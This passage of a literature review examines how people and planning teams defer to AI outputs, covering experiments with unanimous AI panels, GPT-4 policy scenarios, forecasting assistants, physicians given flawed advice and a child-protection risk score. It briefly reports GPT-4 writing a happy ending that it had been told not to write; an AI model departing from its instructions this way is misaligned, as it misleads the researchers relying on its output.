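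Psychological safety is the feeling that one can speak up, ask for help or admit a mistake without suffering for it. It was 0.67 standard deviations lower in groups of two people and one contrarian agent than in all-human groups, while a supportive agent made no measurable difference. Two raters, who did not know which groups included an AI, scored the quality of the discussions from the chat transcripts. Compared with all-human groups, those with one supportive agent scored 0.59 standard deviations higher and those with one contrarian agent scored 0.86 lower. The supportive agent's own messages probably raised its groups' scores, because the raters gave higher scores for engagement and for bringing ideas together.

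The contrarian agent looks better when judged by how much participants' own answers improved. Participants did each task alone before and after the discussion. On the wilderness task, which has an expert solution, people who had talked with another person and a contrarian agent improved 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups, even though their discussion felt worse and scored worse. Such a result is the usual argument for appointing a devil's advocate, human or artificial. But people who had talked with two supportive agents also improved more than those in all-human groups, by 0.62 standard deviations. The wilderness exercise is decades old, so the agents may have helped because they had learned something close to the expert solution. Neither kind of agent produced a reliable gain on the other two tasks.

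Yan and colleagues did not measure whether people adopted the agents' proposals, so we can't tell from their results whether the groups deferred. The results do show that the pleasantness of a discussion is poor evidence of its quality. In groups of two people and one supportive agent, raters judged the discussions to be better, but the participants' own answers did not reliably improve. A planning team will usually know which contributions come from an AI, so it may be less hurt by the AI's objections or less pleased by its praise.

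### When several AIs agree

A team can also see several AI outputs on the same question, or repeated runs of one simulation. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) examined the effect of agreement among AIs in *More Isn't Always Better*. Their 348 participants, recruited in Japan, worked alone. In the main study, 260 of them made 50 predictions each, about people's incomes, reoffending or speed dates. Participants gave a first answer, saw the advice of one, three or five AIs in turn, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was a simple prediction program, right in exactly 70% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-4o put the program's reasons into words.

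Increasing the number of AIs did little by itself. Three AIs raised accuracy slightly compared with one on two of the three tasks (from 70.6% to 73.7% for income), and five did no better than one. People did not consistently follow a larger panel more often, either. What mattered was whether the AIs agreed, as the results for panels of three show:

| Task | Switched to the AIs' answer: all three agreed | Switched: two against one | Kept a correct answer when the AIs' majority was wrong: all three agreed | Kept it: two against one |
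|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

These percentages cover only cases in which the participant initially disagreed with most of the AIs. People were about twice as likely to change their answer when all three AIs agreed as when the AIs were split. This helped when the AIs were right. On the income task, people switched to a correct answer 90% of the time when the AIs were unanimous and 46% when split. But when all three AIs were wrong, people on the same task kept their own correct answer only about one time in five.

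In panels of five AIs, a single dissenter weakened the pressure to conform, and people still became more accurate after reading the advice. A three-to-two split gave no such benefit and seems to have confused people.

Psychologists distinguish two reasons people conform: they think the others are probably right, or they want to avoid the discomfort of standing apart. Participants in this experiment described both. One wrote that "the majority seemed more correct", and another that repeated similar opinions "felt pressuring". But on average, participants reported little pressure, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Asking a team whether it felt pressured by an AI's output may therefore reveal little about how much the output influenced it.

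A weakness of the comparison is that Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomize when the AIs agreed. The AIs agreed more often on cases where the profile pointed clearly one way, so some people may have switched because they took a second look at the profile. When a unanimous panel was wrong, the profile was probably misleading.

Following a unanimous panel is often sensible, but how sensible depends on whether its members make separate mistakes. Suppose five advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. When all five agree, the chance that they are right is:

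0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 98.6%

Suppose the five advisers all repeat one adviser's answer on half the questions and judge independently on the other half. When all five agree, they are right only 74% of the time. If they always repeat one answer, they are right 70% of the time, no more often than one adviser alone. The person reading the advice sees five matching answers in each case.

Repeated runs of a simulation are close to the last of these cases. Suppose the stadium planners had run their simulation 100 times and the northwest exit had come out best in 97. All 100 runs would have used the same language model, floor plan and assumptions about who attends, with only small random differences between them. The result would show that the exit's advantage was not an accident of one run, but not that a real crowd would behave like the simulated one. The early version of the simulation had no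 families in it, and every additional run would have left them out too. If planners respond to agreeing runs as people responded to agreeing AIs, they will be most reluctant to trust their own knowledge when the runs all share an error. Researchers could test this by giving some teams one run and others 100, all based on the same wrong assumption.

### Do groups defer more than individuals?

The comparison by Chiang and colleagues supports the prediction that they do, at least when people see the advice first, find the task hard and must agree on an answer. But it is one experiment with an old algorithm, so the difference is plausible but not established. None of the three later experiments repeats the comparison.

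The finding seems to contradict the research on pairs, who gave outside advice less weight than individuals did. The order of events may explain the difference, because those pairs had already agreed on an estimate, while the groups judging defendants saw COMPAS's prediction before any discussion. The German students were in between, because each had a favourite candidate before the meeting but the team had not yet agreed on one. They abandoned their favourites with one version of Alex and mostly kept them with the other, so order cannot be the whole explanation. The research on pairs also used numerical estimates and advice from people, either of which could matter.

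None of these experiments isolates the effect of sharing an AI output, because none compares groups that share one wrong answer with groups whose members each receive a separate one. Chiang and colleagues gave every group one shared prediction, so their result combines the effect of sharing with the effects of discussion and having to agree.

These tasks also differ greatly from a policy meeting. The participants were students and online workers who would mostly never meet again, and their decisions had no consequences beyond a small bonus. Planners have expertise, which could give more of them the strong opinions that seem to lead groups to reject bad advice. They may also not want to contradict their superiors and colleagues. A planner who doubts a simulation can call the facilities manager or ask for another analysis the next day, while a participant with ten minutes and a fixed profile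 can't check anything. Unlike the people judging defendants, planners may not get to see the AI succeed and fail on real cases before they rely on it.

These experiments differ most from policy teams' work with scenarios in the kind of output the AI produces. In all the experiments that measured reliance, the AI recommended one answer from a short list and the researchers counted how often people chose it, but a scenario may not recommend anything. A team can reject the ending of a scenario about a port strike and still accept its assumption that the strike will begin with the crane operators, or never discuss a second port because the scenario doesn't mention one. Counting how often people agree with an AI would miss both effects.

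## Experiments in which the AI supplies scenarios, forecasts or absent viewpoints

In other experiments, the AI writes a story about the future, lists considerations, helps with a forecast, or raises the objections of someone absent. This material is closer to what a planning team would discuss. Most of these experiments include no planted error for people to follow or catch, so they can't measure automation bias directly. They are better evidence on what people think about once they have such material, and on what the material leaves out.

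### Stories about a law

In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) used GPT-4 to write pairs of stories of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029. The first story in each pair showed generative AI causing harm through the news. They then gave GPT-4 the text of Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires labels on certain AI-generated content, and told it to rewrite the story as if the law were in force. After discarding stories that missed their intended subject, they had 117 pairs. They recruited 234 American residents online and had six of them rate each pair on scales from 1 to 5.

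The average severity of the harm was 3.66 in the original stories and 0.38 lower in the rewritten ones. Raters also thought the harm would affect fewer people with the law in force. Plausibility hardly changed, from 3.94 to 3.91.

GPT-4 determined how well the law worked in each story, so the severity result is not a forecast that the law will reduce harm. In one pair, a reader called Mary feels trapped in partisan news. In the rewritten version, she sees that articles carry an "AI-generated" label, looks for human writers who disagree with them, and makes up her own mind. Raters put the severity of the first version at 4.67 and the second two points lower. If GPT-4 had written that Mary scrolled past the label, raters would presumably have seen less improvement. GPT-4 wrote the happy ending even though it had been instructed not to resolve the harm. The researchers acknowledge that the stories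 mostly assume effective enforcement.

The plausibility ratings don't show that the stories are accurate either. Barnett and colleagues defined plausibility for the raters as "being reasonable to conclude something may happen". It is reasonable to think that Mary may notice the label and that she may ignore it, so both stories could score 4 out of 5 even though they support opposite conclusions about the law. The raters were members of the public who couldn't check events in 2029. They may also have responded to how well the details fitted together, as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters seem to have. A team could reasonably use the ratings to discard absurd scenarios, but not to choose between two sensible ones.

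The stories GPT-4 did not write may matter more to a planning team. The researchers worked from a list of 50 harms, grouped into ten themes, from an earlier study in which people wrote the scenarios. When they gave GPT-4 only a theme and ran the prompt ten times, the stories repeated the same few harms. Nine of the ten stories about well-being covered mental harm and none covered physical harm. Asking for each harm by name worked better, but requests for physical harm still produced stories about anxiety and paranoia, and the researchers never obtained a usable story about discrimination. They could see these gaps because they had the list. A team without one could easily take the repetition of mental harm as a sign that it was the main risk.

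### Broader lists and better ideas

People who work with a language model seem to consider more aspects of a problem. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, published in *Strategy Science*, describes an experiment in which 348 people who had been responsible for business strategy at work watched two startups' Kickstarter pitches, listed the pros and cons of each, and chose the startup they expected to do better. One startup, which sold a water-filter bottle, had succeeded, and the other, which sold a charging and storage product for power sockets, had failed. Some participants had to use a GPT-4o chatbot that had transcripts of the pitches but no information about how the startups had fared. Some participants had only three minutes per startup, including the time it took to watch the video.

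| | No time limit, no chatbot | No time limit, chatbot | Time limit, no chatbot | Time limit, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories covered, both startups together (maximum 20) | 4.1 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Points listed per category | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Chose the startup that succeeded | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |

With the chatbot, people covered more categories but listed fewer points in each. People tend to focus on a product's appeal to customers and overlook matters such as costs, competitors and funding. When there was no time limit, using the chatbot raised the share of points about these overlooked matters from 17% to 42%. Part of this increase came from the experiment's design, because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give pros and cons under the same kinds of strategic criteria that they later used to score the lists. Anyone who copied its answer would therefore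 get a high score for breadth.

The broader lists did not lead to a statistically significant improvement in predictions, but this does not show that the chatbot made no difference. For people under time pressure, a rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 25. Everyone also judged the same two startups, so the experiment measured accuracy on a single question. The chatbot could have appeared to improve foresight just by happening to make water bottles sound attractive, or to harm it by favouring power sockets.

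Another result is relevant to whether people who consult the same model end up thinking alike, but does not settle it. Chatbot users' lists were further from the average list than other participants' lists were. That average covered all 348 participants, 192 of whom had worked without the chatbot, so chatbot users' lists could all have been far from it and still close to one another. Comparing the chatbot users' lists with one another would be more useful to a planning team.

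Chatbot users also felt less ownership of their lists, reported more information overload and remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. Chatbot users with a time limit felt the most time pressure of all four groups, even though people often use chatbots to save time.

Using a model more may therefore not bring more benefit. Cristofaro, Augier and Leoni (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence for managerial foresight*, reached this conclusion from an experiment in September 2023 with 252 professionals who made decisions about new products. They had up to 90 minutes to propose extensions to a new vacuum cleaner. Three of the four groups first had to imagine the company's next ten years. Two of these three used ChatGPT to do so and handed in printed screenshots of their sessions. One had to have between 5 and 15 exchanges with ChatGPT, and the other at least 16.

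Three experts scored the proposals from 3 to 9 for business potential, originality and feasibility. The average was 5.10 for people who had neither imagined the future nor used ChatGPT, and 6.25 for those who had imagined it unaided. Moderate users of ChatGPT averaged 7.20, but heavy users averaged only 5.35, so heavy use cancelled most of the benefit of imagining the future. Many heavy users said the amount of information overwhelmed them, while people without ChatGPT often said they had stuck with their first ideas.

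Cristofaro and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in mental effort, which they measured as time spent on the task. Moderate users spent 61 minutes on average, heavy users 45 and people without ChatGPT 34. Time is a doubtful measure of effort because it includes typing prompts and reading replies. But heavy users had more exchanges than moderate users in less time, so they probably gave each reply less thought.

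The experiment is not good evidence that planners who choose to use a model heavily will do worse. The researchers set a quota, and someone who has run out of questions after ten exchanges may use the other six for filler. They chose the boundary between moderate and heavy use by looking at where scores changed in a pilot with 18 doctoral students and junior lecturers. Adopting 15 exchanges as a rule would be a mistake, particularly with later models that can produce a long report from one prompt. The experts judged how innovative the ideas were, so the scores don't measure whether anyone's view of the next ten years was right.

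### Forecasts from a deliberately poor assistant

Forecasting questions eventually have answers, so researchers can check whether advice made people more accurate. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 online participants to forecast six quantities or events and let them consult an AI assistant. One version of the assistant had instructions based on the habits of unusually accurate forecasters, such as breaking a problem into parts and looking for errors in its own reasoning. The researchers told another version to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened). A control group had an older, weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

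The researchers expected the good assistant to help more than the poor one. Both raised accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. One question produced extreme results, and without it the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the poor one. The researchers had not planned this second analysis, and dropping one of only six questions can change the results a lot.

People using the poor assistant may have improved without being able to separate its useful advice from its bad advice, a skill teams would need to benefit from a flawed scenario. The assistant was a much more capable model than the control group's, and it may have supplied relevant facts and sensible starting figures despite its instructions. If its forecasts were usually better than people's own guesses, even someone who copied them without thinking would have improved. Every group had an AI, so the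 size of the benefit over unaided forecasting is unknown.

Schoenegger and colleagues also suspected that an assistant would pull forecasts towards the same number and make the combined forecast worse. The data did not consistently support this, which counts somewhat against the fear that advice from one model makes people's errors too similar to cancel out. However, each participant talked to the assistant separately and could ask different questions. A planning team that looks at one forecast on a screen gets less varied advice, and its members then talk to each other.

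These results come from early models. In an earlier forecasting tournament, GPT-4 on its own did not do significantly better than assigning every outcome the same probability. A stronger assistant should give better forecasts. When the assistant is usually right, deferring to it does less harm on average, but people also get less practice at noticing when it is wrong.

### Speaking for people who are absent

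Researchers have used language models to bring the views of absent people into group discussions. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried this at a three-day assembly where 19 students wrote sustainability recommendations for their university. The students were volunteers, most of whom already cared about the subject, and no staff took part. In four small groups, the students wrote questions for a panel of experts. A program transcribed the first half hour of discussion and then generated profiles of three fictional people whom the decisions might affect, each with a job, a political leaning and a life story. The students picked one and read generated text describing what that person would object to and find missing.

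The typical invented person owned a small local business and worried about costs. At least two groups later recommended questions to the panel about the effect on small businesses. Students agreed strongly that the tool had started new discussion of missing perspectives, but they found its questions less useful because they were often general or already on the students' list. Students' reported empathy for people who disagreed with them rose over the day. Fulay and Roy don't attribute this rise to the tool, because the students had also been in other discussions and no comparison group did the same exercise without it.

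One student warned that the tool could become a "poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". The program often generated members of the university's facilities staff, who work on the same campus and could have been invited. An AI-generated facilities manager can raise typical concerns, such as maintenance costs. But in the invented stadium case, the group needed to know that a particular lane floods in heavy rain, and a model can't supply this unless someone has given it that information. A generated viewpoint may remind a group to call the real facilities manager, or it may make the group feel that it has already heard the manager's view.

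Whether the AI looks for missing views or for agreement could also affect the position a group reaches. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus or Diversity?*, compared the two approaches at Delft University of Technology, using the model DeepSeek-V4. Sixteen master's students, in groups of four, discussed two Dutch climate policies, compulsory energy improvements to homes and more wind farms in the North Sea. The researchers studied group polarisation, the tendency of people who lean the same way to become more extreme after talking to each other.

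Each group held two 15-minute discussions on different policies, and the AI posted a message every three minutes. In one discussion, the AI compared the conversation with profiles built from a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people, chose a type of person whose view was missing, and argued for that view with evidence from a prepared collection of documents. In the other, it summarised the discussion, pointed out common ground and suggested a compromise.

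When the AI raised missing views, most groups' average opinion moved away from the side they had started on. When it looked for common ground, two of the four groups became more extreme, including one where three of the four students had opposed the policy from the start. Students said the AI that raised missing views introduced more new arguments and helped them understand other opinions, though it did not increase their respect or empathy for people who held them. They found the other version better at identifying common ground.

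Xia and colleagues call these findings descriptive, which is appropriate because there were only four groups. The study also had no discussions without an AI, so the groups that became more extreme might have done so anyway. If the pattern holds in larger experiments, it will matter to policy teams, because people often ask models to summarize points of agreement. In a group that already leans one way, such a summary mostly repeats the majority's arguments, even though it looks neutral. However, making a group more moderate doesn't always make it more accurate. If a group starts out strongly convinced of something true, an AI that always argues for the missing side could persuade it to adopt a worse position.

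In a proposal cited by Xia and colleagues, two researchers who study public deliberation suggest having a model simulate an entire meeting. The model could invent a varied set of participants, write out their debate and end with a report on the options and their trade-offs. In the researchers' trial run, GPT-4o produced a discussion of mental health in schools among characters including a counsellor, a student and a parent concerned about privacy. The researchers suggest using such simulations to train facilitators, who could interrupt the debate and see how the characters respond, or to get a quick sense of likely public concerns when there is no time to consult people. They want simulations to run alongside real deliberations, not replace them, because decision-makers would otherwise be deferring blindly to a program.

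This is an argument illustrated with an example, and the researchers have not tested how reading a simulated debate affects a real one. Because they are uncertain how closely simulated people match real ones, they recommend checking the simulations against interviews and opinion shifts in real groups. Another risk arises if the simulated debate ends in agreement. A team may see a consensus among a counsellor, a student and a parent, even though one model wrote all the characters, and this could sway the team as unanimous AIs swayed Tsuchiya and Baba's participants.

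### Options, confidence and choices

Generated material most clearly changes which considerations people take into account. The people judging startups wrote more about costs and competitors, and the student assembly asked about small businesses. These results are compatible with the narrow range of GPT-4's stories about well-being, because a model can suggest things that one planner would have missed while suggesting much the same things to everyone who asks. Each team would then feel that its view had broadened, but several teams in the same government could still overlook the same risk.

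The effect on final choices is less consistent. Assistants that could give numerical forecasts improved people's predictions, while a chatbot that listed pros and cons had no detectable effect on which startup people chose. That would fit Jovchevski and colleagues' review, which found that people rely more on aids that make recommendations than on aids that support analysis. But the two experiments also differed in their tasks, models and comparison groups, and the startup experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

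Confidence is the least studied of the three. A planner could feel little ownership of a list of scenarios and still assume that it covers everything important. Researchers could test this by giving some teams a set of scenarios that omits a known risk, as GPT-4's stories about well-being omitted physical harm in Barnett and colleagues' study, and giving other teams only the topic. They could then count how many teams raise the missing risk and ask each team how sure it is that its list is complete. If teams with the scenarios mention the risk less often but are more confident, the scenarios will have caused errors of omission even though every story was plausible.

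## Studies of officials and other professionals: does expertise protect against deference?

Few of the people in these experiments were experts on the question they had to answer. Members of policy teams usually are, but it isn't obvious how much their expertise protects them from deferring. The pilots who shut down the wrong engine were also experts, and their instruments were working. An expert may defer less because she can check an output against what she knows. Or she may defer as much as anyone else because she is busy, the system has usually been right, and she no longer checks it routinely.

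*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. These findings give some support to the idea that deference depends mostly on the ability to check. If it does, experienced people should follow wrong advice less often than beginners, and the gap should narrow when an output is hard to check. Experience alone should make little difference if workload and routine matter most.

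Experts can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes research in which distrust of algorithms was strongest among highly trained people, including physicians. In a randomised trial that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, access to GPT-4 did not reliably improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did well on the same task. If a study gives experts only wrong advice, researchers can't tell whether those who reject it are using good judgement or are suspicious of AI advice in general.

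### Officials and police officers

Two public administration researchers ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people follow an algorithm more readily than they follow a person. Participants made decisions about teachers after seeing a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert.

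The researchers took this as a lack of evidence for automation bias. The result does show that calling a prediction algorithmic gave it no extra authority. But people may have given both sources too much weight, which comparing the two can't reveal.

In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it again made no difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers call this selective adherence, and they did not find it in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. They ran that experiment shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more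 alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may already have differed from the earlier participants before the scandal.

Dutch police officers were selective in a related way. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which officers using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. Officers who behave like this will reject many faulty recommendations, but also correct ones that contradict a mistaken hunch. If they accept advice only when they already agree with it, it never changes their decisions and may just make them more confident.

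A planning team could treat scenarios the same way, accepting the one that fits its existing view of a rival government and calling the others unrealistic. An observer might conclude that the team had deferred to the AI, when it had followed what it already believed.

### Knowing about AI

Knowledge of AI may matter as well as knowledge of the subject. In a 2024 experiment on national security decisions, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft and could take advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias. The bias levelled off among people who knew the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about something overestimate their competence.

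The participants were members of the public, not officers or intelligence analysts, and most had presumably never identified an aircraft before. The researchers measured people's knowledge of AI but did not assign anyone to learn about it, so something else about the better-informed people could explain the pattern. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a short course on AI will always make people more careful.

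### Physicians who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians, each of whom had 20 hours of training in using and evaluating AI output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult optional recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

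Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. Their leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the flawed set. Both groups had sound advice in three of the six cases. If they did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about twice as large, or 29 percentage points for the leading diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger still.

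The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap could come from the second group lacking good advice on three cases rather than being misled. A physician who ignored a wrong recommendation but made her own mistake would lower the average just as one who copied it would. Physicians did not fully make up for the AI's errors, but the trial can't show how often they deferred to it.

Other studies suggest that clinical experience helps. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which people made diagnoses with explanations from a language model. Laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation, and this protection grew with clinical experience.

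Experience protected radiologists less. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had actually written the suggestions. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
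|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did much better than their colleagues when the suggestion was wrong, but they still made more wrong ratings than right ones. This fits the explanation based on routine at least as well as the one based on the ability to check, because all 27 radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and could have checked it, but the suggestion usually made checking seem unnecessary.

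Physicians may also fail to learn from results that contradict an AI. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments in which an AI wrongly classified patients into two groups. In the first, a treatment worked moderately well for both groups, and in the second it worked for neither. Physicians trusted the classification in both experiments and did not use the available information to override it. In the second, they also did not notice that the treatment was useless. This is close to the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, since the contrary evidence was available, although the physicians may have looked at it without taking it in.

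Some reports make overreliance seem rarer than it is. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with an image-reading AI, and adopting a wrong AI output harmed accuracy in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, which means that when it was wrong, it misled a pathologist about 10% of the time. The 0.2% is the better guide to the harm this AI would do in daily use, but the 10% is more useful for judging how pathologists would cope with a less accurate one. Even 10% could be too low if they became used to relying on it.

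### Sources that seem to support a wrong answer

Experts could check an LLM's answer more easily if it came with sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had practised for at least ten years after their residency. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw an answer that the model Llama-4 Scout had written from retrieved medical texts, rated whether the cited sources supported it, and gave a final answer. The researchers planted no errors, so any wrong advice came from the model itself.

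Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. Chanda and colleagues reasonably call this discriminating reliance, but it also means that experts gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the model contradicted it. How often they did so depended heavily on the sources:

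| | Physician judged at least one source supportive | Physician judged no source supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's correct answer after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a correct first answer when the model was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting answers with supportive sources was sensible on average. When most raters thought a source supported the model's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the other questions. The problem was the few wrong answers that seemed well supported. The physicians had tried to check these, and checking made them more willing to abandon what they knew.

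The second row of the table is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomise how supportive the sources were. Physicians who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to judge its sources supportive. Either way, asking physicians whether they had checked the sources would not have revealed which of them were about to make a mistake.

There appears to be no comparable trial in which intelligence analysts or senior officials received language-model assessments containing deliberate errors. The medical results are a rough substitute, and nearly all of them concern professionals who worked alone on questions with known answers.

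### Child-protection teams with a risk score

The best evidence on professionals who deliberate together comes from *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a field experiment in a large Colorado county with the teams that decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Three or four teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning. They read out the details of each hotline call, looked up the family's records, and talked until they all agreed on what to do. They sent an investigator to about 30% of families.

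For a random selection of families, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score came from a statistical model that used mainly the household's past contact with child protection to predict whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. The model had no information about the new allegation. Workers knew this, and their training had included examples in which following the score alone would be wrong. For instance, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would score low, but state law would still require an investigation.

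The experiment ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records and combined six kinds of visit, including those for injuries and substance exposure, into one index.

Children whose teams could see the score went on to have an average harm index 0.05 standard deviations lower than other children (p = 0.046). Admissions with an injury fell by 21%, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. They had planned which six kinds of visit to measure, but not how to combine them into the index. All six fell, though none by a statistically significant amount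 on its own at the 5% level, and other ways of combining them gave similar results. The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The teams got this benefit by choosing better among children with similar scores, not by obeying the score. They investigated about as many families as before and were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children. When teams had seen the score, the children they decided not to investigate suffered less harm afterwards. Among the children they did investigate, investigators found an injury in about 11%, up from 6%.

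Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how the new allegation fitted into it. The teams' notes give some support to this. When the score was available, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new" and "prior". Both changes are small, and note-takers who recorded a separate score for each child may have mentioned siblings for that reason alone. The gains were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those with signs of uncertainty in the notes or discussions of at least 15 minutes.

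This is encouraging for policy teams because the shared output seems to have drawn attention to information it lacked, rather than away from it. But the notes don't record who knew what before the meeting, so they can't show whether workers shared more of the facts that only one of them knew.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children would have fared slightly worse than they did when teams made the decisions with access to the score, though the difference could be due to chance. The algorithm alone would also have investigated Hispanic and low-income children more often than the teams did. Giving the score more weight would apparently have helped little, which is evidence that the teams were not relying on it far too little.

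The score also changed how the teams treated Black children. Without it, they investigated Black children with below-median risk far more often than other children at similar risk, but with it the rates were comparable. The experiment included only about 170 Black children, so the estimated size of the change is imprecise. The change is consistent with the smaller racial gap among groups in Chiang and colleagues' experiment.

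Teams made every decision in the county, so Grimon and Mills could not compare them with individuals to see whether teamwork explained these results. They could only compare teams of different sizes, mostly four to six people. The estimated reduction in harm was somewhat greater in larger teams, but the difference could not be distinguished from zero. Some measures of fairness improved more in larger teams. Team sizes were not assigned at random, and Grimon and Mills warn that larger teams may have differed in other ways.

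The experiment also doesn't show how the teams reacted to misleading scores. A low score could have reassured a team about a child who was in danger, much as the silent aid reassured Skitka's students, and the average would still have improved if the score helped with enough other children.

### What experts can check in a scenario

The social workers knew exactly what the algorithm had left out, an advantage that readers of a scenario lack. After they heard the call, they could consider whether the new allegation changed the risk. A labour specialist who reads a generated scenario about a port strike can't tell whether the model gave a recent pay agreement little weight or had no information about it. Some of her colleagues will assume the model took it into account. A risk score is also a single number with a fixed meaning, while a scenario contains dozens of claims and no indication of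 which ones matter to the outcome.

She can check some of those claims easily. If the scenario has the wrong union operating the cranes, she will probably notice, just as experienced physicians noticed bad diagnoses. She can't check in the same way whether a strike would spread to a second port in its third week. Physicians often learn within weeks whether a diagnosis was right, and they have seen many patients with the same disease. Someone who has spent 20 years on labour relations may have seen three large port strikes, all under different governments. She can still judge the scenario's later steps better than a layperson, but there is less reason to expect her experience to protect her as well as clinical experience protects physicians.

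A scenario also crosses several fields, so each expert reads much of it as a layperson. The port scenario might involve labour law, shipping, customs, public opinion and the navy. Suppose it contains one error in each field, and the team has a specialist in each who catches that error 65% of the time. That is about how often the dermatologists resisted wrong advice when they had known the right answer. The specialists would together catch all five errors only 12% of the time (0.65⁵). Colleagues from other fields could help, but they are like the laypeople in the Columbia study, who became less accurate when given a fluent but wrong explanation.

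Adding sources to the scenario would help the specialists check its claims about the present, but it could also cause the problem that Chanda and colleagues found, in a form that is harder to notice. A reader who confirms that two unions work at the port may be readier to believe that they will strike together next spring, which no document can confirm.

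## Policy teams observed working with a shared simulation

Few researchers have watched a policy team use AI-generated material in its own work. Li and colleagues worked with the stadium planners for 16 months, from May 2024 to August 2025. When they described this work, they knew of no policymaking body that had used an LLM agent simulation to make decisions. In a later study, they gave a faster, interactive simulation to what appears to be the same team. Both studies are small, but unlike the experiments, they can cover how a team's attitude to a shared simulation changes as its members correct it, get used to it and act on it.

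### From distrust to trust

The five planners were a senior director for disaster recovery, a senior director for the university's reputation, a director for social media and two emergency specialists. They agreed to advise the researchers, who work at Carnegie Mellon University, but did not promise to use the results. Over the following months they saw five versions of the simulation:

| Date | Simulated people | What the simulation covered | What the planners said about it |
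|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 100 | Students' online reactions to a lockdown | Nobody could check it against real conversations |
| Early April 2025 | 500 | Students leaving a plain rectangle | It lacked aisles, bottlenecks, disabled people, volunteers, the real announcement and a full-sized crowd |
| Late April 2025 | 3,000 | Severe weather in a copy of the stadium | It was credible enough to use in training |
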